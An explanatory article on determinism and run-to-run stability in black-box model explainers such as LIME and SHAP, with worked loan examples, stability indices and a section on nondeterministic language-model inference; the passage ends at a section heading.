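# Deterministic explainers and the random probing of black-box models

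## Black-box models, explainers and random probing

In machine learning, a black box is a model that people study only through its inputs and outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps the model secret. Often the code and every parameter are open to inspection, but modern models have too many parameters for a person to see how a particular prediction comes about, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and one input and returns reasons for the model's output on that input. The two most used explainers for black boxes are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both work on any kind of model because neither requires access to the model's internals.

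Even when a model is highly accurate, people need to know the reasons for its predictions. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because the asthma patients in the training data had been treated the quickest. A hospital that relied on the model would have treated asthma patients later than before. A list of reasons showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have warned the staff.

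Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, based on four features: income, debt, years in the current job and the size of the loan. For one applicant the model outputs 0.9. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know why.

One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each feature, such as debt or income, a number for its contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP both return feature attributions. Another kind is a sufficient reason, a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the predicted class for every input considered that shares those values. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who has high debt and either a low income or less than two years in the job, and this applicant has all three. Then high debt and low income are one sufficient reason, and high debt and a short time in the job are another.

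Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, also require a sufficient reason to be minimal, so that no smaller part of it would still guarantee the decision. They note that a single decision can have a very large number of such reasons. Such a reason is also called a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation (*Logic for Explainable AI*, 2023). The definition depends heavily on what "every input considered" means. It can mean all possible combinations of feature values or only the records in some dataset. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, include the dataset in the question that a user puts to the explainer, along with the model and the input.

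### Probing in three steps

Probing means choosing inputs, querying the model on them, and summarising the answers to build an explanation. A loan officer could do this by hand. If she raises an applicant's income to 40,000, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees the output drop from 0.9 to 0.6, then income evidently matters. The altered application is an artificial input, since there may never have been an applicant with that combination of values, whereas existing data are real records that the explainer did not create.

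Many methods follow this pattern. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 of them, including LIME and SHAP, into one framework defined by three choices: how the method removes a feature from the input, which model output it examines, and how it turns the results into a measure of each feature's influence.

Some methods summarise the black box with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it either for all inputs or near one input. The explainer fits the surrogate to the black box's outputs, not to what borrowers really did, so a good surrogate also reproduces the black box's mistakes. LIME both alters inputs to observe the model's response and learns an interpretable model from its predictions, two approaches that *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) distinguishes.

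The randomness usually comes from the choice of inputs. The loan officer can try a handful of changes and stop, but a program meant to cover the combinations of four continuous features, let alone forty, cannot try them all, so it picks some at random.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based the method on the idea that a model too complex to explain as a whole may still be simple to describe near one input. The version for tabular data, which Garreau and von Luxburg analysed, would treat the loan applicant as follows.

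The program begins by perturbing the input. It divides the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of past applicants. To create an artificial input, it picks one bin per feature, with each bin equally likely, and draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The LIME documentation gives 5,000 as the default number of artificial inputs. These inputs form the neighbourhood, the set of inputs that a local explanation is based on. The program then queries the black box on all of them and stores the predicted probabilities of default.

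Next it weights the answers by closeness. For each artificial input the program records a 1 for every feature that falls in the applicant's own bin and a 0 for every feature that doesn't. An input with m zeros receives the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 1.5 for the bank's model. That makes the weights 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 for one, two, three and four mismatches. This is a slow decline. On average only about 20 of the 5,000 artificial inputs will share all four bins with the applicant, while nearly 1,600 will share none, and each of those still counts 0.41 times as much as a full match. "Local" is a looser word here than it sounds.

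Then comes the surrogate, a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₄z₄, in which the z's are the ones and zeros just recorded. The program looks for the coefficients w that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \text{penalty}$$

Here f(xᵢ) is the black box's output on the i-th artificial input and πᵢ is that input's weight. The penalty keeps the surrogate simple. Ribeiro and colleagues kept it sparse by allowing at most K features, which they selected with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted by least squares. By default, the software package uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, and selects up to ten features in a separate step.

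The explanation is the list of coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest absolute value. For the applicant, it might start with "debt above 8,000: +0.21" and "income below 26,000: +0.17". The first entry means that, with the other features fixed, the surrogate's output is 0.21 higher when the debt is in that bin than when it is in any other.

For text, LIME removes random words instead of redrawing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. One original demonstration used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. For one post, LIME listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words. Findings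 like this helped make the method popular. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates its numbers using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates to a 1953 work by Lloyd Shapley (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*), divides a group's winnings among players who contributed unequally. An explainer treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to machine learning in 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee 2017) then introduced SHAP.

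A coalition S is a subset of the features that the calculation treats as present, and v(S) is the model's average output when only those features are known. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the program usually fills the gaps from background data, such as the records of 100 past applicants, as the SHAP documentation describes. To find v for the coalition that holds only income, the program keeps the applicant's income and copies the debt, job and loan size from each background record in turn. It then queries the model on the 100 resulting hybrids, which are also artificial inputs, and averages the outputs.

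With F for the set of all features, the attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what feature i adds when it joins the coalition S. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what feature i adds over all orders of arrival.

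For example, suppose the bank's model uses only income (feature 1) and debt (feature 2), with v(none) = 0.5, v(1) = 0.7, v(2) = 0.6 and v(both) = 0.9. The features have two possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Income gets 0.25 and debt 0.15. They add up to 0.4, the difference between the applicant's output of 0.9 and the average output of 0.5. The order matters because the two features interact. Income alone raises the output by 0.2 and debt alone by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.4. The formula splits the extra 0.1 equally between them.

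Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, this is the only way to write an output as a sum of feature contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions plus the starting value of 0.5 must add up to the output. A missing feature must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, that feature's contribution must not fall.

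Each feature is either in or out of a coalition, so d features make 2 to the power d coalitions, and every extra feature doubles the work. The bank's four features give only 16 coalitions, but 20 features give 1,048,576. With 100 background records, the exact sum for 20 features needs about 105 million queries to explain one refusal. Programs therefore compute v for a random selection of coalitions and estimate the rest. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP package, has a default budget of 2,048 evaluations plus two per feature. This covers every coalition of up to 11 features, but only about 0.2% of the coalitions of 20 features. According to a notebook in the SHAP documentation, the program is exact for small numbers of features and samples for large ones.

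Kernel SHAP obtains its estimates from a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the regression return Shapley values when it covers all coalitions. For a coalition of s features out of M the weight is

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and a coalition of two gets 0.125. Small and large coalitions get the most weight because they show a feature nearly by itself or the effect of removing it from nearly all the others.

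Researchers are still working on faster estimation. *ShaplEIG* (2026) still describes direct evaluation as feasible only for small to moderate numbers of features. *ShapleyOG* (2026) surveys methods that work within a fixed budget and differ in the coalitions they draw. For example, some pair each coalition with its complement, and some favour the smallest and largest coalitions.

### Samples, seeds and overlap

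A sample is the set of artificial inputs or coalitions that the program drew at random from all the possible ones. The program uses the sample to estimate an exact value, called the target quantity. For SHAP, the target quantity is the full Shapley sum. For LIME, it is the set of coefficients that the fit would approach if the number of artificial inputs grew without limit, and Garreau and von Luxburg derived an explicit expression for it.

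The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated samples. For an average of n independent draws, it equals the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the square root of n. If single draws have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 100 of them give a standard error of 0.03, and halving that to 0.015 takes 400. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a simplified LIME, the number of artificial inputs that guarantees an error below ε grows at the same rate, as 1/ε². Far fewer were enough in the paper's experiments. With a standard error of 0.03, though, a debt coefficient of 0.21 and an income coefficient of 0.19 can easily swap ranks between runs.

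Programs make their random draws with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation that produces a sequence of numbers from one starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. LIME and SHAP both have a seed setting, which is empty by default.

Researchers often compare the features named in two explanations using the Jaccard index, which is the size of the two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If one run names income, debt and job, and another names income, debt and loan size, the sets share two features out of four and the index is 0.5. Zafar and Khan (2019) used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the index, to compare LIME with *DLIME*, their deterministic variant, which replaces the random draws with a cluster of existing records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also report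 this distance in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. For two lists of three features, the index can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. It also ignores order, so two runs that name the same three features score 1 even if the first feature in one list is the last in the other.

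## What determinism means, and how it differs from stability, robustness and fidelity

An explainer can be written as a function of five things:

$$e = E(f, x, D, \theta, s)$$

Here e is the explanation, f is the black box, x is the input to explain, D is the data available to the explainer, θ stands for the explainer's settings and s is the seed. In the loan example, f is the bank's default model and x is the application. D might be the records of 100 past applicants, and θ includes choices such as the kernel width and the number of artificial inputs.

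An explainer is deterministic if the seed makes no difference:

$$E(f,x,D,\theta,s)=E(f,x,D,\theta,s')\quad\text{for all } f, x, D, \theta, s \text{ and } s'$$

A deterministic explainer gives the same explanation every time it runs with the same model, input, data and settings. If any of those four changes, the explanation may change too.

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, instead define determinism by procedure, as "the avoidance of randomization steps". BELLA is their method for explaining numerical predictions from existing records. The two definitions usually agree, but a program could work through the 16 coalitions of the loan example in random order and still arrive at the same Shapley values every time, apart from rounding. It would meet the definition by output but not the definition by procedure. The definition by output fits the complaint better, since Radulovic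 and colleagues worry that the same data can lead to different explanations.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse with determinism

Run-to-run stability is a matter of degree, while determinism is a yes-or-no property. A deterministic explainer is perfectly stable, but perfect agreement in a test doesn't prove determinism. If one run in twenty gives an unusual feature list, ten runs will still all give the usual one about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A randomised explainer can be stable enough in practice, for instance if its scores vary by 0.001 between runs and the features it ranks have scores 0.05 apart.

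Robustness concerns how similar the explanations are for two different inputs, x and a nearby x′. Suppose a deterministic explainer sorts past applicants into clusters and bases each explanation on the nearest cluster. An applicant with a debt of 7,990 may land in one cluster and an applicant with 8,010 in another. The two could get quite different explanations, even though each would get the same explanation on every run. Sometimes the explanations should differ, because the black box treats the two applicants differently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) therefore applies its version of this property only to small changes that leave the model's response nearly identical.

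Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every input get the same explanation, even if their internals differ. (Model multiplicity is a different concept, in which equally accurate models give different outputs.) A deterministic explainer that only queries the model is always implementation invariant, because both models return identical outputs. An explainer that reads the internals may not be. For example, one model might double the debt feature in a single unit, while another adds it to itself using two units. An explainer that counts the internal units connected to each feature would explain these models differently, even though their outputs are always the same.

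Agreement between methods is how closely the explanations from two explainers match, such as those from exact Shapley values and LIME. Both explainers could be deterministic and still disagree on every applicant, because they calculate different quantities. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, calls such agreement "coherence" and distinguishes it from consistency.

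Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the black box. A deterministic explainer can have low fidelity. For example, a straight line fitted to a sharply curved model can give the same wrong coefficients every time. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, argues that a method that gives identical inputs different explanations cannot be accurate. That is true if "accurate" means exactly right, since two different numbers can't both equal the target quantity, but it is too strict as a general rule. If the exact contribution of debt is 0.20, an explainer that returns 0.19 on one run and 0.21 on the next is much closer than a deterministic one that returns 0.35 every time.

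### Hard cases

An explainer that returns "debt, income, job, loan size" for every applicant and every model is deterministic, perfectly robust and implementation-invariant, yet it never queries the black box. It would score zero on "input contrastivity", the share of inputs, or pairs of inputs, that receive different explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources on how to evaluate explanations, lists this measure. But a program that shuffled the features according to the application number would score well, also without querying the black box. And if a model uses only debt, "debt" is the right explanation for every applicant despite the zero score, so only a comparison with the black box can show whether an explanation is correct.

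LIME with its seed set to 42 returns the same list every time. This would make it deterministic if the seed counted as a setting. The definition above doesn't count it as one, so LIME is still a randomised method, though fixing the seed makes its runs repeatable. Seed 43 might give a different list, and nothing about the applicant or the model is a reason to choose 42. A programmer would still be right to call the bank's software deterministic if the seed is fixed at 42 in its code.

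Setting a seed may also leave some randomness uncontrolled. When Hwang and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP with a limited number of coalitions, the seed meant to fix the coalition draws had no effect, so they could not attribute all of the variation to the background data.

With only four features, a program can compute the full Shapley sum exactly, without a random seed. The result is deterministic even though the inputs are artificial, as long as the background data stay the same. Hwang and colleagues explain that the background data are part of the definition of the target quantity. If the program draws 100 new background records for each run, each run computes the exact value of a different quantity.

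Suppose the bank's deterministic explainer relies on a file of past applications, and the bank adds last month's applications to it. The same applicant may then get a different explanation. This doesn't violate the definition, because D has changed. But to reproduce an explanation a year later, the bank must keep the old file, model and settings.

Reordering the rows of the file can change an explanation even though the records stay the same. Suppose the explainer uses the five nearest past applicants, and the fifth and sixth are equally far away. Many programs keep whichever comes first in the file. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups of records, has the same weakness. Honegger notes that one common version is certain to find an optimal solution only if ties are disregarded.

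Rounding adds a smaller effect. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a program that added the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time, and got 102 different sums. The true sum was zero and every result was within 10⁻¹⁶ of it, so differences of this size could alter a list of reasons only where two features are practically tied.

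An explainer like this is deterministic if D means the file in its given order, but not if D means the set of records. Surely D usually means the set. Sorting the records by a fixed rule before each run, such as by application number, makes the explainer deterministic in both senses.

### Randomness and artificial inputs are separate choices

Whether an explainer is random and whether it creates its own inputs are two separate questions, which gives four combinations.

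| | Artificial inputs | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | LIME with its default settings | MAPLE |
| **Deterministic** | Exact Shapley values with fixed background data | DLIME, BELLA |

MAPLE, as Radulovic and colleagues describe it, uses a random forest to weight real training records, then fits its explanation to the weighted records. A random forest is a collection of decision trees grown with random choices, so a new forest generally produces new weights. SLISE, which also works on real records, can vary because its starting points are random. A bank could make MAPLE's explanations repeatable by growing the forest once and storing it, but a second bank with the same data and settings might store a different forest.

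The table shows that neither property implies the other. MAPLE uses existing data but is not deterministic, and the exact Shapley calculation is deterministic but is not limited to existing data.

The literature often conflates using synthetic data with sampling at random. Radulovic and colleagues object that leading methods rely on synthetic data, "which introduces uncertainty". Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, recommend declaring synthetic data as a source of variability. Both are right about LIME, which draws its artificial inputs at random, but a fixed grid of artificial inputs would produce no variation between runs. There may be other good reasons to distrust invented loan applicants. For example, the model may behave oddly on people who could not exist. Such concerns are about fidelity and realism, and they apply equally when the invented applicants are the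 same in every run.

### How published lists state the requirement

Several authors have listed properties that a good explanation should have. Most of these lists include something close to determinism, but under different names.

Sokol and Flach propose that every explainer come with a fact sheet. Under safety, they ask for "explanation invariance", which has two parts. An explainer is "stable" if it gives the same explanation for the same inputs, which they suggest testing by measuring how much its explanations vary over several runs. It is "consistent" if similar data points get similar explanations, and if explanations of one data point are comparable across different models or training runs. Their "stable" is therefore close to determinism, and their "consistent" combines robustness with comparability across models or training runs.

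Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" differently, to mean that identical inputs have identical explanations. It is one of the Co-12, twelve properties they derived from the conceptual literature before reviewing 361 papers on explanation methods. They say that in practice consistency addresses how deterministic a method is, but they also include implementation invariance under the same name. An explainer could therefore be deterministic without being implementation invariant, or the reverse, and a single consistency score would not distinguish the two cases.

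| List | Same explanation on a rerun | Similar explanations for similar inputs | Match with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol and Flach | stable | consistent | soundness, completeness |
| Nauta and colleagues | consistency | continuity | correctness |
| Radulovic and colleagues | determinism | robustness | fidelity |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | consistency | continuity | fidelity |

Honegger adds to the confusion by calling the first of these properties "identity" and using "stability" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. A reader who sees an explainer called "stable" or "consistent" has to check which list the term comes from.

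Dembinsky and colleagues define consistency as stable results over repeated evaluations. They sorted the measures they found into 41 groups, of which 18 directly target fidelity and only two directly target consistency. One consistency group compares repeated runs on the same input and model, either by counting identical explanations or by averaging their similarity, and they consider it necessary only for nondeterministic methods. The other compares explanations under different settings. A deterministic explainer can do badly on this comparison, because the definition of determinism holds θ fixed. If DLIME's explanation is debt with 10 neighbours and income with 20, someone still has to choose the number of neighbours.

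Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, turned the consistency property of Nauta and colleagues into a formula:

$$\text{repeatability}(x,u)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{sim}(u,u^m)$$

Here u is an explanation of the input x, and u¹ to uᴹ are further explanations of x made with different seeds. The function sim measures the similarity of two explanations. Schiller and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the features. Both equal 1 for identical explanations.

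The scores depended heavily on the choice between cosine similarity and rank correlation. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, LIME scored 0.947 by cosine but 0.128 by rank, and SHAP scored 0.964 and 0.005. A rank correlation near zero means that the order of features in one run barely predicts the order in the next.

The likely reason is that the features received nearly equal numbers. Schiller and colleagues also measured how evenly each explanation spread its total over the features, on a scale where a perfectly even spread scores the maximum of ln 11, or about 2.398. SHAP scored 2.378. When 11 numbers are almost the same, the explanation vectors from different runs point in nearly the same direction, but tiny errors decide the order of the features. Anyone who plans to show people a ranked list should therefore test whether the ranks stay the same across runs.

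These scores don't carry over directly to ordinary uses of LIME and SHAP. In the experiment, LIME and SHAP explained the model's uncertainty about a wine rather than its prediction, using a technique that Schiller and colleagues say is not valid for explainers that sample. The researchers included both explainers to see whether their own measures would detect the problem.

The same experiment shows how far stability and robustness can diverge. SHAP had the worst repeatability by rank but was the most robust of the five explainers. It scored 4.5 on a measure of relative change, where lower is better, while the three deterministic explainers scored between 24 and 26 and LIME scored 510. SHAP's almost even spread may also explain its good score, because it leaves little room for change.

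### When the black box itself varies

The deterministic explainers in that experiment did not reach a repeatability of 1 either. Integrated Gradients, which involves no sampling of its own, scored 0.979 by cosine and 0.967 by rank. The variation came from the model, because Schiller and colleagues estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network for each prediction and measures how much the predictions differ.

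The definition of determinism assumes that the black box f is a fixed function. If f gives different outputs for the same input, a deterministic explainer passes that variation on to the explanation. Users can reduce this variation by fixing the model's own seed, if they have access to it, or by storing the model's outputs and reusing them. BELLA needs only a dataset and one recorded output per record, so it makes no new queries to produce an explanation.

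Hosted language models vary in a less obvious way. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In one widely repeated result, 1,000 requests at temperature zero produced 80 distinct completions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites this figure in a discussion of what records would allow somebody to replay an AI system's decision. The figure comes from an article by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and generated 1,000 tokens per completion. The most common completion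 occurred only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause was rounding, combined with the number of other people using the server. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may differ.

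Thinking Machines Lab rejected the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. The server is also deterministic in the sense that it would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests from all its users. But a single user controls only her own request, so the output appears random to her. Whether a system counts as deterministic therefore depends on what one includes among its inputs, as with the order of the rows.

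After He and his colleagues replaced the relevant parts of the program with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%, and describes using a seed for each request so that outputs can be repeated at higher temperatures too.

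The figure of 80 in 1,000 comes from one prompt, one model and long answers, in which one early difference can change all the text that follows. It is not an estimate of how often a model would change a one-word classification. The problem is more general, though. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses significantly. Mahale concludes that a replay is valid only if the hardware and software stay exactly the same, and that temperature zero with a fixed seed is not enough.

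Before running any explainer, a user can test a hosted model for nondeterminism by sending it the same input many times, at busy and quiet hours. If the outputs differ, an explainer that queries the model each time it runs may give different explanations on different days, even if the explainer itself has no random step.

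## Why LIME gives different explanations for the same input

LIME can give one applicant different reasons on different runs, even when the bank's model always returns the same output for the same application. Each run draws new artificial inputs, fits a new surrogate to them and ranks the features by the surrogate's coefficients. A small difference between two samples can therefore change which feature ranks first.

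### From random inputs to a different ranking

LIME's coefficients vary from sample to sample because a linear surrogate usually doesn't fit the model exactly. The model's outputs contain no noise, so if they were an exact weighted sum of LIME's ones and zeros, a least-squares fit would recover the same coefficients from any reasonably varied sample.

Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for applicants with both high debt and low income, and 0.5 for everyone else. High debt then adds 0.4 for low-income applicants and nothing for others. The surrogate has only one coefficient for debt, so the fit produces an average of 0.4 and 0 that depends on how many low-income applicants the program happened to draw.

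Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, give an approximate formula for the resulting spread of the coefficients:

$$\text{Var}(\hat w)=\sigma^2 A^{-1}(X^\top \Pi X)A^{-1},\qquad A = X^\top \Pi X+\lambda I$$

X is the table of artificial inputs, Π holds their weights, λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and σ² measures how badly the surrogate fits. The spread of the coefficients grows with the misfit and shrinks as the total weight of the sample grows. A stronger penalty also shrinks the spread, but it pulls the coefficients towards zero.

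The spread between runs can change how LIME ranks two features when their coefficients are close. Suppose the coefficients LIME is estimating are 0.30 for debt and 0.28 for income, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.03. The difference between the two estimates averages 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042. Income ranks above debt whenever sampling error lowers the difference by more than 0.02, which happens in about 32% of runs.

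| Artificial inputs | Standard error of each coefficient | Runs with income ahead of debt |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 32% |
| 20,000 | 0.015 | 17% |
| 500,000 | 0.003 | about one in a million |

With 5,000 inputs, two runs would give different orders 43% of the time. If income's coefficient were 0.20 and the standard error stayed the same, the order would reverse in less than 1% of runs. So LIME can be close to useless for ranking features with nearly equal coefficients, even when it is quite reliable about large differences.

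Limiting an explanation to a few features can make it vary more between runs, because a tiny difference then decides whether a feature appears at all. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) demonstrated this with an exactly linear formula, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, and 1,000 random inputs per run. Lasso adds features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the output. In about 20% of runs, it added x₃ before x₂. A least-squares fit on all three features would have found the exact coefficients every time, but stopping at two features would have left out x₂ instead of x₃ in those runs.

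Zhou and colleagues also ran LIME 20 times on a formula in which two features had slopes of 5.2 and 5. LIME chose the same top three features in every run, and the same top five. The average Jaccard index for the top four was 0.79, the value that results when each of the two features takes fourth place in about half of the runs. With 1,000 artificial inputs, LIME's ranking of the two features was almost random.

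### Early measurements

Studies of LIME's variation began around 2019. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, described three sources of uncertainty. Two are the random sample and the choice of settings, such as the number of artificial inputs and how far they spread from the original. The third is that explanations can make the same model look credible on one input but not on another. Only the random sample affects determinism, because determinism is defined for a fixed input and fixed settings.

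A model's credibility is a separate matter from the stability of LIME's explanations, as a text example shows. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into electronics and cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, 100 runs of LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which are relevant to cryptography. For another post, the selected words were uninformative. The model may in fact have relied on irrelevant words, so more sampling wouldn't necessarily produce a more informative explanation.

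In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a decision tree to divide artificial data into six regions, with three of eight features mattering in each. They ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In three regions, LIME favored the features that defined the boundaries over those that mattered inside. When they drew LIME's samples ten times closer to one of these points, it identified the right features. The main problem in those regions was bias, which a larger sample from the same wide area would have reproduced more consistently.

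LIME was stable in one experiment. Researchers trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features for both: juvenile felony count, number of prior offences, days in jail, race and age.

Visani and colleagues proposed two indices so that users could check their own case. Both compare repeated runs in pairs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common:

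$$\text{VSI}=\text{average over pairs }(a,b)\text{ of }\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}$$

Here F is the set of features a run selects, and p is the number of features in each set. Two sets of three features that have two in common score 0.67, while their Jaccard index is 0.5.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses the variance formula to put a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient, then counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. This test is lenient because, if the intervals have the right width, they fail to overlap only when the two estimates differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs. The rate is the same for 100 artificial inputs as for 100,000, because noisier estimates have wider intervals. A low CSI suggests that the coefficients vary more than the formula predicts, but they can still vary a lot when the CSI is high. The standard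 deviation of each coefficient across runs measures this variation more directly.

In the paper's example, which is close to the bank's problem, Visani and colleagues trained a model on loan applications from several Italian financial institutions and ran LIME ten times for one reliable borrower. With one kernel width and penalty, the explanations were consistent, and the main reasons were the borrower's credit bureau score and the absence of months with unpaid instalments. With another width and penalty, the explanation changed from run to run. *OptiLIME* (2020) later automated the choice of width to find the most stable explanation that still fits the model acceptably.

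### Why a narrow kernel can ruin image explanations

For images, LIME divides the picture into regions and hides each one with a probability of one half. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of the instability of these explanations to the weights in the regression. In their analysis, an image with m hidden regions receives the weight

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is the kernel width. At the default width for images, 0.25, hiding a single region reduces the weight from 1 to e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. Hiding 10 regions out of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. In the bank example the problem was the opposite, since applicants who matched on nothing still had a weight of 0.41.

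Very few of LIME's random samples are close enough to the original image to get much weight. With 20 regions there are 1,048,576 combinations of hidden and visible regions, and only 21 of them hide at most one region. Even a set of 16,384 random images contains an average of about 0.33 such images. The weighted data therefore have almost no influence compared with the ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient close to zero. The ranking of regions then depends on the tiny differences that remain between coefficients.

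Tan and colleagues ran LIME on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. With more than 2,000 artificial images per run, the average Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was about 0.4, which means two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions. For one photograph, the index between two seeds was still below 0.4 at 16,384 images. Removing the proximity weights made LIME clearly more stable at small kernel widths, while removing the regularization penalty helped only a little.

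These figures depend on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues explicitly set it to L2, or straight-line distance. Under cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the weights would not collapse. At the same width, an image with one of 20 regions hidden would keep a weight of 0.99, and an image with half of them hidden would keep 0.25. Both the distance setting and the width are therefore worth checking when running LIME on images.

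GLIME draws its samples near the input, whereas LIME draws them everywhere and gives most of them little weight. GLIME-Gauss adds small random noise to the input. GLIME-Binomial hides regions, as LIME does, but keeps each one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. As the number of samples grows, GLIME-Binomial approaches the same target quantity as LIME. At a width of 0.25 with only 128 samples, the Jaccard index was 0.872 for GLIME-Gauss and 0.952 for GLIME-Binomial.

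The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because at that width the formula keeps each region with a probability of 0.9999999. Only about two samples in a million from a 20-region image would differ from the original at all. A few hundred samples would almost always be identical copies of the picture, which contain no information about which region matters, and an explainer that receives the same data in every run will be stable. Tan and colleagues report a better local fit for GLIME than for LIME, so the program they ran may have been less extreme than the formula. GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem, but it measures the response to slight changes throughout the image rather than the effect of hiding regions.

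Ordinary sampling error also makes explanations vary, even when the weights aren't tiny. At a width of 5, where all samples count, GLIME-Binomial scored only 0.661 with 1,024 samples because its top 20 regions still changed from run to run.

### Drawing samples until the order is clear

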